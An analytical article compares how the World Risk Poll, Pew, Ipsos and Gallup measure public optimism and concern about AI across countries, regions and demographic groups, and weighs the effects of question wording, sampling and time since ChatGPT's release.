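Many readers see Ipsos's average second-hand. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026, for example, bases its section on global opinion on Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. It uses Pew for other topics, such as trust in governments to regulate AI. When the Index and Ipsos report the same level of optimism, both figures come from one survey, which uses online samples and gives New Zealand and Indonesia equal weight. The Index notes that the set of countries has changed since 2022, so its averages for different years are not strictly comparable.

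## Where the surveys agree and disagree about the same countries

Comparing one country at a time avoids the problems of averaging and of different country lists. The table does this for ten countries, using the 2021 World Risk Poll, Pew's spring 2025 survey and the AI Monitor from Ipsos (2026). Pew offered a middle answer and the Poll did not, so the table also gives the favourable share among people who took a side. For Americans in the Poll, that is 32/(32 + 34), or 48%. The same calculation doesn't work for Ipsos, whose respondents could agree that AI made them both excited and nervous. For Nigeria, South Africa and India, the Poll's figures are for the surrounding region.

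| Country | Poll 2021: help / harm (%) | Favourable share of those taking a side | Pew 2025: excited / concerned (%) | Favourable share of those taking a side | Ipsos 2026: excited / nervous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 / 34 | 48% | 10 / 50 | 17% | 33 / 64 |
| South Korea | 70 / 15 | 82% | 22 / 16 | 58% | 74 / 40 |
| Japan | 62 / 13 | 83% | 16 / 28 | 36% | 47 / 31 |
| China | 56 / 13 | 81% | Not surveyed | – | 83 / 40 |
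| Germany | 59 / 20 | 75% | 17 / 29 | 37% | 37 / 41 |
| Sweden | 58 / 14 | 81% | 22 / 31 | 42% | 36 / 57 |
| Kenya | At most 25 / 57 | At most 30% | 17 / 31 | 35% | Not surveyed |
| Nigeria | 30 / 37 (Central and Western Africa) | 45% | 20 / 24 | 45% | Not surveyed |
| South Africa | 24 / 37 (Southern Africa) | 39% | 18 / 30 | 38% | 68 / 53 |
| India | 31 / 36 (Southern Asia) | 46% | 16 / 19 | 46% | 79 / 63 |

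In the United States, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Sweden, the favourable share is roughly 25 to 45 points lower in Pew's survey than in the Poll. In Nigeria, South Africa and India, it is almost the same in both surveys.

### Wary Americans and hopeful South Koreans

Americans are wary of AI in every survey. In Gallup's 2026 results, the United States is one of three countries out of 37 where negative feelings outweigh positive ones. The other two are Egypt and Palestine. A Gallup scientist told Gault that people's general stress there may affect how they see AI.

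The American result does not fit well with one explanation of the Poll's country rankings. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested that people tend to welcome a technology when their country leads in developing it, because they expect to share in the profits. That fits South Korea, Japan, Germany and China, which were all among the top ten countries for private investment in AI, but the United States was also a leader.

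The Foundation points to religion as a possible reason. In 2021, 58% of Americans said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe. Of the Americans who said religion was important, 25% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 43% of other Americans. If only 31% of Americans had been religious and each group had kept its views, "mostly help" would have risen from 32% to about 37%. The figure for Northern and Western Europe was 48%, so religion could account for about a third of the gap.

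South Koreans were the most hopeful people in the Poll by net optimism, and the least likely to be mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey. South Korea and Israel were the only countries of Pew's 25 where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The 2024 International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration of research institutions, produced a similar result. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that, in the 29 countries it covers, South Koreans and Japanese were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

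According to TechSpot, 76% of South Koreans in Pew's 2026 survey said AI would lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, tying with Australia for the highest share of any country surveyed. People can like a technology and still expect it to put others out of work, so a survey about jobs would rank South Korea very differently from one about excitement.

Respondents in China were favourable towards AI in both surveys that covered the country. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese telephone respondents may have answered cautiously and Ipsos's panel skews urban and educated.

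### What changed after ChatGPT

Pew has asked Americans its question in the same wording since 2021, which makes it possible to separate changes over time from the effects of survey method. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
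| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread. Ipsos found the same timing with a different question and different samples. Nervousness is higher in every country than in the first AI Monitor, published in January 2022, but almost all of the increase came in the first year. In the United States, the share of people who are nervous has been 63% or 64% in every wave since 2023. American opinion therefore seems to have shifted quite suddenly and then held steady.

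Pew's series began in 2021, the year of the Poll's second wave. That year, 33% of Americans who took a side in Pew's survey were mainly excited, compared with 48% who chose "mostly help" in the Poll. Time can't explain much of that 15-point gap, so it must come from the questions and the samples. By 2025, Pew's figure had fallen 16 points, to 17%. About half of the 31-point gap between the Poll's 2021 figure and Pew's 2025 figure therefore comes from method and half from time, though sampling error could shift the split by several points.

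Two of Pew's own surveys suggest that question wording explains most of the half of the difference attributed to method. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 Americans in February 2026, and that 16% said AI's impact on society would be positive while 40% said negative. The favourable share of those two groups combined is 29%. Pew's question about concern and excitement, asked four months later, gives 15%. The February question is closer to the Poll's, and it produced a favourable share about 14 points higher for the same polling organisation.

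The Poll asked about respondents' countries rather than their own lives, but that probably doesn't explain why its results were more hopeful. In the same February survey, Americans were gloomier about society than about their own lives, on which 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Gallup's 2026 results show a similar pattern internationally. Chalfant reports that among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

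Pew came closest to the Poll in both date and wording in 2019–20, when it asked people in 20 publics whether AI was good or bad for society. Its summary was titled *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, while the headline finding of the 2025 report was that more people were concerned than excited. These two headlines are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that results depend more on the question and the year than on who runs the survey.

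### Europe and Japan

In 2021, Northern and Western Europe was the second most hopeful about AI of the Poll's 15 regions, with 48% expecting it to help and 27% expecting it to harm. In 2025, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited about AI in all ten European countries that Pew surveyed.

In Ipsos's 2026 results, Europeans were less excited about AI than average, but no more nervous. An average of 39% in its European countries were excited, compared with 51% across all 32 countries, while 50% were nervous, the same as the overall average. In Germany, only 41% were nervous, but only 37% saw more benefits than drawbacks, the second-lowest share after Canada.

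In Ipsos's survey, the English-speaking countries are the most nervous about AI. Canada and Australia are highest at 67%, followed by New Zealand (65%), the United States (64%), Ireland (63%) and Great Britain (62%). India, at 63%, is the only other country in that range. Gallup's "Worried West" is a similar group. Its scientist told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were near the top for worry. He had not yet seen results from Germany or France, so "West" may turn out to be too broad a label.

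Differences in sampling method probably explain little of the drop in the favourable share between the Poll and Pew in Germany and Sweden. Gallup interviewed people there by telephone in 2021, as did Pew's contractors in 2025, so the main remaining explanations are question wording and change over time. The favourable share fell by 38 points in Germany and 39 in Sweden, compared with 31 in the United States. If wording and time had the same effects in all three countries, they would account for about four fifths of the drop in Germany and Sweden. The rest could be sampling error, or opinion may have worsened more there than in the United States.

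The American split may not apply to Europe. In Germany, 53% chose Pew's middle answer, compared with 38% in the United States, so the German share comes from fewer than half of respondents. Many Germans could believe that AI will mostly help their country and still have mixed feelings about having more of it in their lives. Measuring how much German opinion changed would require asking the Poll's question there again after 2022.

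Since 2023, European countries have moved in different directions on Ipsos's question about benefits and drawbacks:

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% |
| Great Britain | 46% | 46% | 43% | 38% |
| Sweden | 39% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

Germany's 12-point fall in one year is too large to be ordinary sampling error. But German nervousness also fell that year, from 46% to 41%, so people seem to have become less impressed with AI rather than more frightened of it.

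Half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, as many as in the United States, but only 45% were nervous in Ipsos's, below that survey's average. The surveys were about a year apart, and both aimed for national samples. The most likely cause is the difference in wording, and translation may contribute, since the words for "concerned" and "nervous" may not be equally strong in every language.

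In Japan, the favourable share fell from 83% to 36%, the largest drop in the table. But the Japanese are among the least nervous respondents in Ipsos's survey. In Pew's survey, 55% of them chose the middle answer and only 28% were mainly concerned, so the low favourable share reflects a lack of excitement more than widespread worry. Some of the change is probably real, because the share of Japanese respondents who were nervous in Ipsos's survey rose from 23% in 2023 to 31% in 2026.

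### Africa and India

Eastern Africa was the only region in the 2021 Poll where more than half of people (51%) expected AI mostly to harm their country. Majorities said so in Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%). Expectations of harm were also more common in low-income countries (35%) and lower-middle-income countries (34%) than worldwide (28%), according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

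More recent surveys often give the opposite impression. Google describes emerging markets as the most optimistic about AI, with 69% of people in India and Mexico excited, compared with 33% in the United States. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey in ten African and South Asian countries, where young people appeared generally more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives. But young adults and internet users are not typical of a whole population. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one report that found 97.5% of Kenyan adults online had used an AI tool in the past month, and another major report that put Kenya's usage at 8.7%. The two reports may define use differently, but a survey of only online adults would miss most of the gap between these figures.

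Pew's interviewers visited people at home in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India, so its results are a better test. They support the Poll's direction, but less strongly. The share of people who were mainly concerned exceeded the share who were mainly excited by 14 points in Kenya and 12 in South Africa. In Nigeria and India, the gaps of 4 and 3 points were small enough to be sampling error, and a fifth to a quarter of people gave no answer.

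Pew found that 16% of people in India were mainly excited about AI, while 79% of Ipsos's affluent Indian sample agreed that AI made them excited. Sampling must explain some of this gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because Google's figure for excited Americans is also about three times Pew's, and most Americans are online. The questions clearly produce different levels of enthusiasm even where internet access hardly affects who is sampled.

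Nigerians may since have become more optimistic about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 27% of them expected AI to lead to more jobs and 26% expected it to lead to fewer. Nigeria was the only country where the first group was larger. Reports on the survey disagree about whether excitement now exceeds concern there. TechSpot names Israel as the only country leaning towards excitement. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, adds Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh, and reports that 25% of Nigerians were excited, up from 20% in 2025. TechSpot may have counted only leads larger than the margin of error, which could explain the difference.

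Gallup's 2026 results look more hopeful, but they leave out people who have not heard of AI. In the median country, 81% of adults had heard of it. Going by Pew's 2025 survey, only about half of Kenyans had.

People in poor countries now look more hopeful than people in rich ones, although they have not become clearly optimistic. The table suggests that opinion changed mostly in rich countries. In 2021, the Poll found more fear of harm in poorer countries. By 2026, a chapter heading in the report by Lippert and colleagues described concerns as "especially widespread in high-income countries". Nigeria's favourable share, at 45%, hardly changed between the two surveys, but it was far below Germany's in the Poll and is above it in Pew's survey.

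That stability has two possible explanations. Pew's wording may lower the favourable share in Africa and India by about 15 points, as it seems to in the United States, in which case opinion must have improved by a similar amount. Or the wording may matter less there and opinion may have stayed much the same. Comparing the Poll with Pew's survey cannot show which is right, because neither organisation asked the same question in these countries both before and after ChatGPT's release. Ipsos did so in India and South Africa, where nervousness rose, but its online samples are weak evidence about people there who are poor or offline. The Poll's regional figures add uncertainty, since Nigeria may have differed from its neighbours. Kenya has its own figures, but the rise from at most 30% to 35% is within the margin of error.

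People in poorer countries are not always more enthusiastic about AI. Of the 29 countries surveyed by the International Social Survey Programme, the Philippines had the most worried respondents on all three measures: job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

### Men and women, young and old

Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues attribute only 5 to 7% of the variation in their three measures to differences between countries, so where someone lives is a weak predictor of their views.

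The gap between men and women is the most consistent pattern. Men were more hopeful in the Poll, more positive in Ipsos's survey, and often more likely to see AI as good for society in Pew's 2019–20 survey. In the Poll, women were 7 points less likely than men to expect AI to help but only 2 points more likely to expect it to harm. Pew's later question also shows a gap in concern, though only in some countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 47% of women and 32% of men in the United Kingdom were mainly concerned.

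Age differences are less stable. In 2025, 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. In 2026, however, Ipsos found that people under 35 were the most likely to be excited (56%) and also the most likely to be nervous (52%). АПН reports that older people were still more concerned in Pew's 2026 survey, but that young people accounted for the recent growth in concern, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* describes the same trend among Americans. Anyone relying on surveys from 2025 or earlier could easily overstate how comfortable young people are with AI now.

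More educated people tend to view AI more favourably, but less educated people are often less likely to give an opinion, which complicates the comparison. In about half of Pew's countries in 2025, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, and in several they were also less likely to answer. In many middle-income countries in 2026, however, more educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with less education were more often unsure.
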